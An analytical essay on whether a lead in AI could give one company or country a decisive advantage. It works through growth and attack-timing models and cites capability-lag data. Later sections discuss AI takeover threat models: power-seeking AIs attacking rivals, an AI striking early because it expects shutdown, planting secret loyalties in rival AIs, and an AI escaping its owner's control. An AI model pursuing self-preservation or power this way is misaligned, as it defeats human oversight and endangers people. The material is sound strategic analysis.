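| Pace of progress | Lead needed | Actual lead if the speed-up is private | Actual lead if the speed-up is shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 years | 1 year | 1 year |
| 10 | 3 years | 1 year | 5 weeks |
| 100 | 16 weeks | 1 year | 4 days |

If competitors share the speed-up, the project's lead stays at a thirtieth of what it needs to dominate them, however fast progress becomes. If only the project speeds up, its lead is more than three times what it needs by the time its progress is 100 times as fast. So Kokotajlo's conclusion still holds after his correction only to the extent that competitors don't share the leader's speed-up.

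The rule may also overstate the advantage of a lead of a few days. Whatever the leader wants to do with its better AI, some steps may take weeks in the physical world, no matter how quickly it can plan them.

Kokotajlo's revised view is fairly uncertain. He still predicts that a decisive strategic advantage is more likely in an AI transition than in earlier accelerations, because leaks and spying probably won't speed up as much as AI research. But he no longer knows whether this outweighs the automatic shrinking of leads.

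### Inside one actor or across all of them

In most real cases, the acceleration will be partly private and partly shared. Kokotajlo thinks that doing about 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough to give one corporation a decisive strategic advantage.

If 30% of the leader's doublings came from secret ideas, a rough calculation shows how far behind a follower would be when the leader's software has improved 367-fold, a point in the first table. A follower that finds the same ideas three months late is only about two times behind. One that never finds them has had 70% of the doublings, so its software has improved about 62-fold and it is six times behind. With a secret share of 10%, the follower is behind by a factor of between 1.3 and 1.8. Leads of this size are valuable, but it isn't obvious that any of them would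 let a company take over the world, at least without a further advantage in money or chips.

The secret share might grow, though. While people do most AI research, a company gets many of its ideas from papers and from staff it hires. Once its own AIs do the research, more new ideas will appear first inside its data centres. Chan and colleagues note that companies use their best research AI internally first, and that a great deal of automation could happen without outsiders seeing it. A reader commenting on the forum version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that leaks will fall sharply when no human holds the important secrets. The reader thinks even a small country could then outgrow everyone else with a head start of years, or perhaps months, if nobody attacked it or cut off its trade.

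The lag can depend on the pace of progress. In Coefficient Giving's model, a country automates a task once machines become cheaper than its workers. If machines are ten times as expensive relative to wages in one country as in the leading economies, and their cost halves every three years, that country automates about ten years after them. If AI made the cost halve every year, the lag would fall to a little over three years, because machine prices fall for everyone. The essay's central scenario keeps the lag at ten years, based on how slowly poor countries took up earlier technologies.

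Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) applies the same distinction to whole economies. If American and British output both double every thirty years, an American economy eight times the size of Britain's stays eight times the size. If growth speeds up as an economy gets bigger, and each country relies only on itself, the larger one grows faster and eventually produces almost all the output. But countries that trade extensively grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading in this model, the countries that produce the other three-quarters could trade among themselves and outgrow it.

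So a country or bloc would need more than half of world output to pull away from everyone else by this route. Forethought thinks the United States might reach that share after developing human-level AI, and that the United States and its allies together already have it. Even then, followers could copy technologies the leader had worked hard to invent. Forethought tentatively concludes that a leading country, probably the United States or China, could outgrow the world, but only with a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. American companies would be competing to sell that technology abroad, so the US government would have to block sales that would make the country richer.

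## What closes or widens the gap between competitors

How far ahead a leader gets during a takeoff depends on its lead at the start and on how much its competitors learn from it along the way. Researchers can measure today's leads, at least roughly. Predicting how much competitors would learn is harder, because some ways of learning from a rival would speed up along with AI research and others wouldn't.

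### How long anyone stays ahead

OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, had the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year. The second-longest lead, according to Epoch AI, was a little over three months, held by OpenAI's o1. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed 17 times after Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and that the median model led for about seven weeks.

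The margins can be small too. When Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took first place in June 2026, it scored 161 to GPT-5.5 Pro's 160, ProPakistani reported of the Anthropic and OpenAI models. The best score had been rising by about a point a month, so the lead equaled roughly a month of progress.

The seven-week figure is only a loose guide to how far apart the top companies are. Two equally good companies that released models in alternate months would keep swapping the lead. The figure also measures how long a model stays at the top, not a company, so when a company replaces its own best model, that model's time at the top ends even though the company is still in first place.

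Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are further behind. Between January and May 2026 they trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, according to Epoch AI. Its October 2025 estimate was three months, or about 7 points.

A four-month lag seems too short for an 8-point gap, since the best closed models took about eight and a half months to gain 8 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. This is partly because the test for catching up is lenient. An open model counts as having caught up with an older closed one if it scores higher in at least 5% of simulated re-scorings. If its central estimate has to be higher, the average lag is six months. Open models also tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder at improving scores on public ones.

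The gap between countries is similar. Every top-scoring model since 2023 has come from the United States, and Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months. The lag has ranged from 4 to 14 months.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how far open models trail the leading closed models in hacking ability. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier.

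These figures show how long open models took to match the closed models of late 2025 and early 2026. In April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and AISI doesn't claim to know how soon open models will repeat them. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GLM-5.2 and judged it probably the best open model at hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. In October 2026 Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was 6 to 7 months behind on a different set of hacking tests, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Because the tests differ, this doesn't necessarily mean the gap has widened again.

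Followers may partly make up for weaker models by running more copies of them. At advertised prices, AISI would have paid $12.50 a task for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for the open DeepSeek V4-Pro on tasks that both models solved every time. The same money would buy about 45 times as many attempts with DeepSeek's model. That helps when one success in many attempts is enough, but not when the weaker model can't do a necessary step at all.

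A lag of four to seven months is short compared with a 17-month explosion, so today's followers would have started their own explosions well before the leader's pace had risen tenfold. But if nothing leaked between the companies, the leader's software would by then be about 18 to 50 times as good as theirs, according to the growth equation used earlier.

### Leads that outsiders can't see

All of these figures compare models that people outside the company can test. Epoch AI warns that leading companies don't always release their most capable models, for reasons of safety, business or competition. If both competitors hold models back for a while before releasing them, then

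true lag = lag between releases + leader's delay − follower's delay

Suppose the leader uses each new model privately for four months before releasing it, while the follower releases its models after one month. If the follower seems four months behind, judging by release dates, it is really seven months behind. The gap can also be smaller than it seems, because a secret government project that never released anything could be close to the leader without appearing in any comparison.

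As research speeds up, the same delay between building a model and releasing it hides more progress. If the leader stopped releasing models, followers would soon match its last public one, and public scores would make the gap appear to close even as it grew.

### What closes the gap

As research speeds up, a rival's method of catching up keeps pace only if AI can speed up the method's slowest step. Learning from published work can keep pace, because copying a paper or a downloadable model takes minutes, and AIs can read and test new ideas much faster than people can. But the company that made the discovery has to choose to publish it. The leader's reasons to publish probably weaken as research speeds up, because a secret that puts it far ahead within weeks is worth more than one that helps a little over a year.

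Staff probably won't move between competitors much faster than they do now, since they still have to negotiate, give notice and settle into a new job. Engineers who leave will also take less knowledge with them as AIs make more of the discoveries.

A follower can also ask the leader's AI many questions and train its own model on the answers, a method known as distillation. This gets faster as training gets faster, but the follower needs access to the leader's model. If the leader released each model four months after finishing it and distillation took another month, a follower that relied on this method would always be at least five months behind. The follower could also end up imitating the model's answers without learning how the leader built the model.

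A leader that sells access to its AI helps its rivals immediately. A rival that rents the AI as a researcher shares in the leader's speed-up, as in Kokotajlo's example of a wind that pushes both cars. However, the leader can stop selling at any time, and it would have the most reason to stop just when its AI became good enough to transform a rival's research.

Stealing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, could quickly close most of a large gap. If a rival six months behind took a month to copy the weights and get the model running, it would then be one month behind. Breaking in may take much longer, but the rival can do that before the intelligence explosion starts.

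Theft would also be more valuable than it is today, because a stolen AI that can do AI research helps build its own successor. A thief with as many chips as the leader might stay about a month behind. With fewer chips, it would fall behind again and have to steal the next model too.

Finally, a follower can make the same discoveries itself. Its own AIs speed this up, and hints about what the leader did can speed it up further. For example, an AI can work back from a published fix for a security flaw to the flaw itself. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. A finished AI model reveals much less about how its developers made it, but published papers, prices and job advertisements might still give a follower's AIs something to work from.

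A leader can quickly shut off publication, distillation and sales. It has much less control over theft and rediscovery, both of which could become faster as AI improves.

### What widens the gap

Secrecy can take effect within days, and the resulting loss of sales has little time to matter if the intelligence explosion lasts only a few months. But AIs that do the research can be copied, so one successful theft could reveal more than any departing employee could remember.

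Extra chips widen the gap much more slowly. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) cites building times of 2.5 to 6.5 years for a chip factory and 1.25 to 5.5 years for a data centre. So in an explosion that lasts months, a leader can count only on the chips it already has and any it can rent or buy from existing stock.

Reinvested revenue is subject to the same delays. The world spent about $103 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025, or roughly 0.4% of world output at an annual rate. Spending could rise a great deal if AI became very profitable, but money earned during a short intelligence explosion would mostly pay for data centres that opened after it ended.

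Export controls also act slowly, because a rival keeps the chips it has already installed. The short article *Decisive Economic Advantage*, which introduces Sytsma's work of the same name, gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, which a Chinese company released in January 2025. Despite American export controls, it seemed to match the best American models at a fraction of the cost by using computing power more efficiently. Chinese models have still trailed American ones since then. Controls may be part of the reason, but the average lag of seven months isn't enough to tell how large a part.

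The same article argues that two countries can converge in the ability of their best AI without converging economically. A country with equally good models but far fewer data centres can't put as many AIs to work. Having fewer data centres may matter less over months than who has the best research AI, but it could matter more over years.

### A model of two blocs

Sytsma's model, which RAND published in February 2026, covers this longer contest. In it, a leading bloc and a following bloc compete for up to 20 years with AI that can do any human job. A lead becomes a "decisive economic advantage" when it widens by itself, so that no realistic policy by the follower can restore the balance in time. This advantage is weaker than Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, because a much richer bloc may be unable or unwilling to dominate the other.

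The model tracks five gaps between the blocs:

- x, the gap in technology, meaning how good the AI is
- z, the gap in deployment, meaning how much of the AI is at work in the economy
- h, the gap in hardware to run it on
- k, the gap in other capital, such as buildings and machines
- y, the gap in income

Each gap is a logarithm. A gap of 0 means the blocs are level, 0.7 means the leader has about twice as much, and 4.6 means it has 100 times as much. In simplified notation, the gaps change each year as follows:

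dx/dt = a·x + p·z

dz/dt = b·z + q·x − (a penalty if z is greater than h)

dh/dt = c·h + m·y

y = 0.3k + 0.7(x + z)

The coefficients a, b and c measure how each gap affects its own rate of change. If a is −0.14, a technology gap left alone closes by half in about five years, as the follower imitates the leader. If a is positive, the gap widens on its own, which is what Sytsma means by an intelligence explosion.

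The other coefficients link the gaps. The leader's AI improves with use (p), and better AI has more uses (q). The leader also spends some of its extra income on hardware (m). When hardware is short, h replaces z in the equations for technology and income, because a bloc can learn and earn income only from AI it can run.

For the first 3 to 24 months, outside advantages widen the gaps in technology, deployment and hardware. These advantages then fade, and the feedbacks determine whether the blocs converge.

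There are four cases, depending on whether hardware is short and how quickly investors respond to higher productivity.

| | Enough hardware | Hardware is short |
|---|---|---|
| Capital adjusts quickly | Technology and deployment decide whether the gap grows, and income follows at once | Growth depends on whether the leader can buy its way past the shortage |
| Capital adjusts slowly | The same test applies, but the income gap takes longer to appear | Income, hardware, deployment and technology can reinforce one another after delays |

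Slow investment gives the follower more time to catch up, but if there is enough hardware, it never makes a growing technology gap shrink.

### When the gap grows

With enough hardware, the blocs converge only if a + b is negative and a × b is greater than p × q. The first condition means that, overall, the gaps tend to close more strongly than they tend to grow. The second means that this tendency to close outweighs the "flywheel" in which use improves the AI and better AI gets more use.

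Suppose a and b are both −0.2, and the leader starts about 11% ahead in both technology and deployment (a gap of 0.1 in each). If p and q are both 0.1, the gaps halve about every seven years, and after 20 years the leader is only about 1% ahead in each. If p and q are both 0.3, the gaps double about every seven years. After 20 years the leader has about twice the follower's level in each, and with fast investment its income is more than four times the follower's. Each gap would shrink on its own, so the gaps grow in the second case only because of the loop between technology and deployment.

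A hardware shortage weakens this loop by limiting how much AI the leader can use, but it can also protect the leader if only the leader can afford more hardware. With fast investment and a negative a, the gap grows when p × m exceeds a × (c + m). This means that the leader turns income into hardware, hardware into experience and experience into better AI faster than imitation and the follower's own building can close the gaps.

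A leader could pull away without an intelligence explosion. Its AI doesn't have to improve itself, and its ideas can leak steadily, as long as its money and experience build up faster than the leaks can offset.

### Four thousand runs

Nobody knows the right values for most of these coefficients, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, drawing each value at random from a wide range. The runs covered four head starts and two speeds of investment, with 500 runs for each combination.

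Some ranges have a historical basis. The range for b comes partly from the spread of smartphones, which took about four years to go from 10% to 50% of users. But p and q have no precedent, so Sytsma let them vary from 0 to 1.

The table shows where the runs stood after 20 years. In each cell the first figure is for fast investment and the second for slow.

| Head start | Converging | Diverging, but less than 100-fold | Leader's income at least 100 times the follower's |
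|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% / 24% | 34% / 38% | 46% / 39% |
| 6 months | 20% / 22% | 27% / 33% | 53% / 45% |
| 12 months | 21% / 20% | 23% / 34% | 57% / 46% |
| 24 months | 22% / 20% | 16% / 21% | 62% / 58% |

A longer head start hardly changes how often the blocs diverge, but it makes an extreme, hundredfold gap more likely within 20 years. With a gap that large, if both blocs spent a tenth of their income on hardware, the leader's yearly hardware budget would be ten times the follower's entire annual output. In the middle column, the leader is on average only about 30% richer than the follower after 20 years. These gaps count as divergence because they are growing, but few people would call them dominance.

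The results depend on the ranges that Sytsma chose, so they don't show that dominance is likely in the real world. The model draws *a* uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five-eighths of the runs have a positive value and therefore contain an intelligence explosion. In this model, a positive value also guarantees that the gap will eventually grow.

Splitting the runs by the sign of *a* makes the results clearer. The percentages below are approximate because they assume the random draws matched the range exactly.

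| | Runs | Converging | Diverging, but less than 100-fold | At least 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With an intelligence explosion | About 2,500 | 0% | 22% | 78% |
| Without one | About 1,500 | 56% | 38% | 5% |

Sytsma concludes that an intelligence explosion is sufficient for a decisive economic advantage but not necessary. The table supports this, but only 82 of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap had no explosion. In 80 of those, the leader pulled away by reinvesting in hardware, and in the other two by the flywheel alone. The flywheel often starts the divergence, but then the leader runs short of hardware and reinvestment takes over.

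The 5% figure is less certain. At the middle of the ranges, with a = −0.15, the two sides of the hardware condition are nearly equal, at 0.026 and 0.028. A small change in how much a leader reinvests, or in how quickly the follower builds, could therefore reverse the result in many runs.

The intelligence explosions in the model are also slow, taking about ten years on average to produce a hundredfold income gap, and the other routes usually take longer. Multiplying every coefficient by ten would shorten the ten years to one without changing who won. But the hardware coefficients can't rise that much if factories and data centres still take years to build. In a one-year takeoff, reinvestment would therefore matter little, and the outcome would depend mostly on software and the chips each side already had.

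The top value of a is also questionable. Sytsma bases it on Eth and Davidson's estimates of how much automation would speed up software progress. He assumes that half of this progress matters to the wider economy and that a quarter of the speed-up is unavailable to the follower. By this calculation, the leader pulls ahead by about 0.53 a year on the logarithmic scale, which Sytsma rounds down to 0.50.

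That is a steady rate, but the model multiplies a by the existing gap. The two agree only when the gap is 1, meaning the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. In the model, the leader pulls away too slowly when the gap is smaller than 1 and too quickly when it is larger.

### What the follower can still change

Sytsma also tested what would happen if the follower tried to hold the leader back once the leader's income reached five times its own. In "full-stack denial", the follower tries to slow the leader's research, restrict its supply of computing power and make it harder for the leader to turn income into hardware. In "ecosystem containment", the follower tries to keep the leader's AI out of other countries, for example through technical standards and rules on government purchases.

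The table covers only runs that would otherwise have reached a hundredfold gap. The delays are averages for the runs that reached it anyway.

| Follower's response | Avoided, with an explosion | Delay, with an explosion | Avoided, without one | Delay, without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 0.4 years | 30.1% | 2.6 years |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 0.9 years | 67.5% | 4.9 years |
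| Strong denial | 11.5% | 1.3 years | 92.8% | 6.9 years |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 0.1 years | 19.3% | 1.3 years |

If there is no intelligence explosion, the leader depends on several links between income, hardware and learning, and denying it hardware and sales weakens many of them at once. During an intelligence explosion, the technology gap widens by itself, so these restrictions mostly delay the result.

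If the follower begins strong denial while the gap is still small, it avoids a hundredfold gap in about 25% of the explosion runs, but this share falls quickly as it waits. Sytsma concludes that timing may matter more than strength, since a follower that waits for proof of a decisive advantage may be too late to do much about it.

That conclusion fits the runs with an explosion better than those without one. Without an explosion, strong denial works almost as well when it starts somewhat later, and making denial stronger raises its success rate from 30% to 93%. These figures come from only about 80 runs, so they are less certain than they look.

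The results against an explosion are also poor because even strong denial lowers a by only 0.06, and a can be as high as 0.50. Stealing the leader's models might lower a much more if it greatly sped up the spread of ideas, but Sytsma didn't test that. The model also leaves out the cost of denial, which a bloc with a fifth of its opponent's income could struggle to pay.

Other simplifications make lasting dominance look more likely than it may be. The coefficients never change, so a growing gap can grow forever. Sytsma notes that if followers caught up faster when they were further behind, the gap in some of these runs would level off, though at a very large size. The model also leaves out most trade between the blocs and assumes that AI does what its owners want. If AI couldn't replace all human labor, the timing and size of the gaps would change, but a decisive advantage would still be possible.

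The model has only two blocs, so it also can't represent several weaker competitors pooling their chips and research, or the leader buying off some of them. Three followers with 40% of the leader's income each would be clearly behind individually, but together they would have more income than the leader.

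## When a lead lets one actor stop the others

A leader can be a hundred times richer than its rivals, or have far better AI, and still not prevent them from building a superintelligence. To remain the only one with a superintelligence, it has to disable them before they can protect themselves. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (Beren, 2026) describes the usual plan as building the first self-improving AI and hoping that it improves fast enough to cripple rivals who may be only slightly behind.

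### Lag, attack and defence

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein worked out what this plan requires in *The polarity problem*, which still seems to exist only as a draft. The actors in their model are AIs that seek power for themselves, but the arithmetic would be the same for companies or states. It uses four lengths of time:

- takeoff time (TT), from an AI's creation until it is acting on its own and is able to attack or defend
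- lag time (LT), between the start of the leader's takeoff and the start of the follower's
- attack time (AT), which the leader needs after its takeoff to plan and carry out an attack
- defence time (DT), which the follower needs after its takeoff to plan and put up a defence

An attack permanently disempowers a rival that hasn't finished its defence, but fails against one that has. Takeoff in this sense can end before an AI is superintelligent.

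Counting from the start of the leader's takeoff, the leader can attack after TT + AT. The follower starts later, so its defence is ready after LT + TT + DT. The leader prevails if

TT + AT < LT + TT + DT

Takeoff time appears on both sides, so it cancels out:

AT < LT + DT

Take the rival from earlier that was three months behind, and suppose that an attack takes a month and a defence takes two weeks.

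| | Two-day takeoff | Two-year takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Leader attacks | Day 32 | Month 25 |
| Follower's defence is ready | About day 106 | Month 27.5 |
| Leader's margin | About 2.5 months | 2.5 months |

This appears to contradict Bostrom, who thought that the length of a takeoff largely determines how many projects survive it. In the two-year case, the two projects' takeoffs overlap for 21 months. But the overlap doesn't help the follower, because in the model no AI can attack or defend until its own takeoff is over.

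Bostrom also thought the shape of a takeoff matters. In one of his examples, a takeoff lasts a year and the leader is six months ahead. An AI needs nine months to reach the crossover point, where its own work drives most of its improvement, and three more to become a strong superintelligence. The leader therefore becomes a strong superintelligence three months before the follower reaches the crossover, which Bostrom considered a decisive strategic advantage. In the model, the leader wins only if it can complete an attack within six months plus the follower's defence time. Its large lead in ability matters only if it changes one of those times.

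### Putting in numbers

The inequality favours the attacker. If attacking and defending take equally long, any lag advantage is enough for the leader to win. The leader also wins whenever the lag alone is longer than the attack takes.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use this to calculate a minimum chance of a single winner. They imagine someone who expects the lag to be months, the other two times to be days, and a defence to take about half as long as an attack. This person might assign the following probabilities to the six possible orderings.

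| Longest to shortest | Probability | Does the leader win? |
|---|---|---|
| Lag, attack, defence | 0.70 | Yes |
| Lag, defence, attack | 0.20 | Yes |
| Defence, attack, lag | 0.01 | Yes |
| Defence, lag, attack | 0.01 | Yes |
| Attack, lag, defence | 0.04 | Depends on the exact times |
| Attack, defence, lag | 0.04 | Depends on the exact times |

The first four rows add up to 0.92. The true figure could be higher, because the leader can win even if the attack takes longest. With an attack of ten days, a lag of seven and a defence of five, the leader wins by two days. If the defence takes only two days, the leader loses by one.

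Their other method gives each time a normal distribution. The paper doesn't specify a unit, but days will do.

| Lag (mean, standard deviation) | Attack | Defence | Chance of a single winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 3 | 6, 1 | 3, 1 | About 1 |
| 15, 3 | 30, 3 | 3, 1 | About 0.003 |

In the second row, lag plus defence averages 18 days, 12 days less than the attack. The standard deviation of that difference is the square root of 3² + 3² + 1², or about 4.4 days, so the leader would have to beat the average by 2.75 standard deviations.

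These examples show how the model works, but they aren't forecasts. The second also assumes implausibly precise knowledge. If all three standard deviations were three times as large, the leader's chance would rise from 0.3% to about 18%.

In the model, whether current leads would let one actor stop the others depends on how those leads change during the takeoff. If Chinese models stayed about seven months behind American ones, any attack that took less time than that would succeed. If shared ideas cut a lag to nine days, as in the earlier example, a month-long attack would come too late against a defence that took two weeks.

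### How speed comes back in

The gap between two competitors stays the same through takeoff only if both takeoffs last equally long. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention that they might not, because making an AI safe could also make it slightly less capable. A follower might also move faster by imitating the leader. Such differences matter more when takeoff is long. Suppose the leader's takeoff lasts two years, and a follower that starts three months later can retrace its steps in 20 months. The follower finishes in month 23, a month before the leader. If the leader's takeoff lasted two days, the same proportional reduction would save the follower only eight hours.

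The model also assumes that nobody starts a defence until after their own takeoff. Governments could start when they notice the leader's takeoff, or years earlier. Suppose their defence takes 12 months from the day the leader's takeoff begins, and the leader's attack takes one month once its takeoff ends. With a two-day takeoff, the attack finishes almost 11 months before the defence is ready, whereas with a two-year takeoff it finishes 13 months after. The length of the takeoff then affects the outcome, and Bostrom's conclusion holds again, provided that people or weaker AIs can build a defence that works against a much better AI.

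Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that very advanced AIs would also attack and defend faster. The table shows what happens if both attack and defense become four times as fast, with all times in months.

| | Lag | Attack | Defence | Lag plus defence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 3 | 12 | 2 | 5 | Follower survives |
| Attack and defence speed up | 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 3.5 | Leader wins |
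| The lag shrinks too | 0.75 | 3 | 0.5 | 1.25 | Follower survives |

If everything speeds up equally, only the dates change. The leader benefits when the time needed for an attack shrinks proportionally more than the lead in months. Kokotajlo's question about private and shared progress applies here too, with attack time as an added factor.

Finally, the model treats success as all or nothing. Economists who study conflict often assume instead that the chance of victory depends on both sides' resources. In the simplest version, the leader's chance is its own strength divided by the total. A leader 1.6 times as strong as its rival then wins about 62% of the time, one 11 times as strong 92%, and one 150 times as strong more than 99%. These ratios are the gaps in software quality given earlier for a three-month lag at different stages of an explosion. Software quality isn't the same as fighting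 strength, so the percentages are only illustrative. But Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that once ability affects the odds, the shape of the takeoff matters after all.

### Reasons not to attack

In the basic model, the leader attacks automatically. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein then let it choose by weighing the possible outcomes. If p is the chance of success, the leader attacks when

p × V + (1 − p) × F > N

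where V is the value it places on victory, F on a failed attack and N on not attacking. Suppose victory is worth 1 and not attacking is worth 0.5. If failure is worth 0.4, the leader attacks whenever its chance is better than about 17%. If failure is worth −10, it needs a chance better than about 95.5%. So the penalty for failure can matter more than the odds. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect leaders to attack and followers to defend in almost every case, unless failure is very costly.

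They think letting the follower attack as well makes little difference. Its attack works only if LT + AT is less than the leader's defence time, and the leader might destroy the follower while it prepares.

Uncertainty about who is ahead matters more. Suppose the leader finishes its takeoff one month before the follower, and an attack takes four months to prepare and a defence takes two. The leader can strike four months after its takeoff ends, but the follower's defence can be ready after three. The follower therefore survives if it defends, but not if it spends the time preparing an attack. The leader wins by attacking only if the follower has neglected to defend. An AI that can't tell whether it is ahead has a strong reason to defend first. Competitors could create this uncertainty by keeping their best models secret, though one with good spies might still know who is ahead.

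Having several rivals also discourages attacks, because the leader has to divide its resources and succeed every time. If it had a 92% chance of defeating each of five rivals, and the outcomes were independent, it would have only a 66% chance of defeating all five. But the outcomes would not be independent, since a method that worked on one rival would probably work on similar ones.

The model leaves out bargaining, which could let both sides avoid a fight. But Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think AIs would have reasons to misrepresent their strength and couldn't trust each other to keep a deal. The leader could still gain by attacking later, whatever the follower conceded. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein finds similar obstacles to bargaining between AIs and people, partly because AI capabilities are hard to measure. The leader might still keep its promises if it had enough to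 gain from trade, in which case several powers would survive.

### What an attack takes

Nobody has measured attack time, which includes designing the attack, making whatever it needs, putting everything in place, and becoming confident enough to go ahead. Faster thinking mostly shortens the design. Suppose people would need ten months to design a weapon, two to manufacture enough copies and one to deploy them. An AI that worked 100 times as fast would finish the design in three days, but manufacturing and deployment would still take three months.

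In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that the first country with human-level AI could dominate the rest, partly because of limits on manufacturing. They cite earlier research suggesting that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones. With robotics lagging, AI may not speed up weapons production enough to give that country dominance. They also doubt that a one-step lead would be decisive. If AI improves through many levels, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29.

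Hacking doesn't require a factory. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think it favours attackers when neither side has invested much. If a system has 100 flaws and each side finds one at random, there is a 1% chance that the defender has fixed the one the attacker found. If the defender finds and fixes all 100, the attack fails. AI could shift the advantage to either side, depending on how thoroughly defenders use it.

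Even a hack that only delays a rival could give the leader time to disable it permanently. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, suggest that a leading project could sabotage its competitors' training runs or make their AIs secretly loyal to itself. Suppose a decisive attack takes six months, and the follower would be safe after three and a half. If sabotage quickly sets the follower back three months, the leader's attack succeeds with two weeks to spare. The basic model leaves out this possibility because it allows only one attack.

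### A first strike without a rehearsal

Some followers already have a defence in nuclear weapons, which make an attack ruinous as long as enough of them survive to retaliate. Being much richer or better armed isn't enough to coerce a country that can retaliate in this way. In November 2025, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace discussed with Luisa Rodriguez whether AI could take this defence away. Winter-Levy noted that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has little leverage over Russia on matters that Russia cares about enough.

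A leader could remove that ability by destroying all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once, cutting them off from the people who give the orders, or shooting down the missiles after launch.

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. They can stay submerged for months in tens of millions of square miles of noisy ocean, and seawater blocks radar. AI might combine faint signals from thousands of sensors, but the attacker has to find every submarine at the same time. If a rival had ten at sea and the attacker had an independent 95% chance of finding each one, it would have only about a 60% chance of finding all ten. A single missed submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

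Defenders also have cheap countermeasures, such as playing submarine sounds underwater, building decoy missile trucks, or hanging netting over roads. Rodriguez found it striking that a follower wouldn't need AI as good as the leader's to do this.

Missile defence would take years to build, and rivals would see it coming. According to the full interview at the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, the United States was considering spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Hacking a rival's command networks could be much faster, and Winter-Levy considered it the most plausible way for AI to help. But some countries have prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry sealed letters that may tell their commanders to retaliate, and the Soviet Union built a system to trigger retaliation automatically.

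The attacker can't rehearse any of this. Testing malware on a rival's real nuclear network could look like the start of a war, and a simulation can only be as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of a secret system. No general can practise against every submarine at once. Even a strike that destroyed 95% of a rival's 400 warheads would leave 20. A 95% chance of destroying all of them still wouldn't be enough for the leader who valued failure at −10.

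A very fast takeoff would weaken this protection. Winter-Levy compared the speed of AI progress with the speed at which threatened states adapt. If AI suddenly became much better at analysing the satellite images a country already collected, its rivals might not know that their missile trucks had become easy to find. They would be far more likely to notice a network of sensors across the ocean. He still expected some delay, because armed forces have to test new technology, change their plans and avoid provoking an early strike.

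Those institutional delays apply to governments, though. An AI acting for itself wouldn't have to persuade a president, and it might care much less about losing cities. But it would still have to find the submarines, and it would need power stations and data centres that a nuclear war could destroy.

Nuclear deterrence does not protect every competitor, since most states have no nuclear weapons and neither does a rival company in the leader's own country. Even a nuclear power might not start a nuclear war over the secret sabotage of its best data centre. A threat to retaliate is believable mainly when the attack endangers something vital, such as the survival of the government.

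### Domination without a hard takeoff

Kokotajlo argued from history that a modest lead might be enough to dominate the world. Sotala reaches a similar conclusion in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* by considering what an attacker needs. An AI needs only one offensive ability that exceeds humanity's defences, and enough practical skill to manage afterwards. In Sotala's example, an AI becomes good enough at biological warfare to overwhelm human society but is only moderately good at production and logistics.

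A small advantage in the right skill could be enough for an AI to take over, because attackers often need to succeed only once, while defenders have to succeed every time. So the debate about how far AI can surpass human intelligence may matter less than it seems. The capability an AI needs also depends on its goals. An AI whose goal is to make living people happy can't use methods that kill them, so it may need to be much more capable to take over than one without that goal.

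An AI that depends on people to run its power stations has a reason not to destroy their society, since it would then have to rebuild what it needs. It might still attack early if it expected people to shut it down. A reader's comment on the essay adds that this reason weakens as the economy becomes more automated, because machines can then keep the power on. A gradual takeoff could therefore make it easier for an AI to survive its own attack.

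This argument mostly concerns one AI against human defenders. If other companies and governments have AIs of similar ability, those AIs can look for the same weaknesses and fix them, so an attacker needs a larger advantage to succeed. Gradual progress makes such defenders more likely, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will use them well.

### Losing control of the lead

A company or country has a decisive advantage only while it controls the AI that provides it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that an intelligence explosion puts this control at risk, because people have less time to notice and correct problems. Even if an explosion is likely, it may not give any human leader a lasting advantage, because the leader might lose power to its own AI or gradually hand over so many decisions that nobody is really in charge.

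This gives a government good reason not to count on victory. It is weaker evidence that several powers would survive, because an AI that escaped its owner's control could itself become the singleton.

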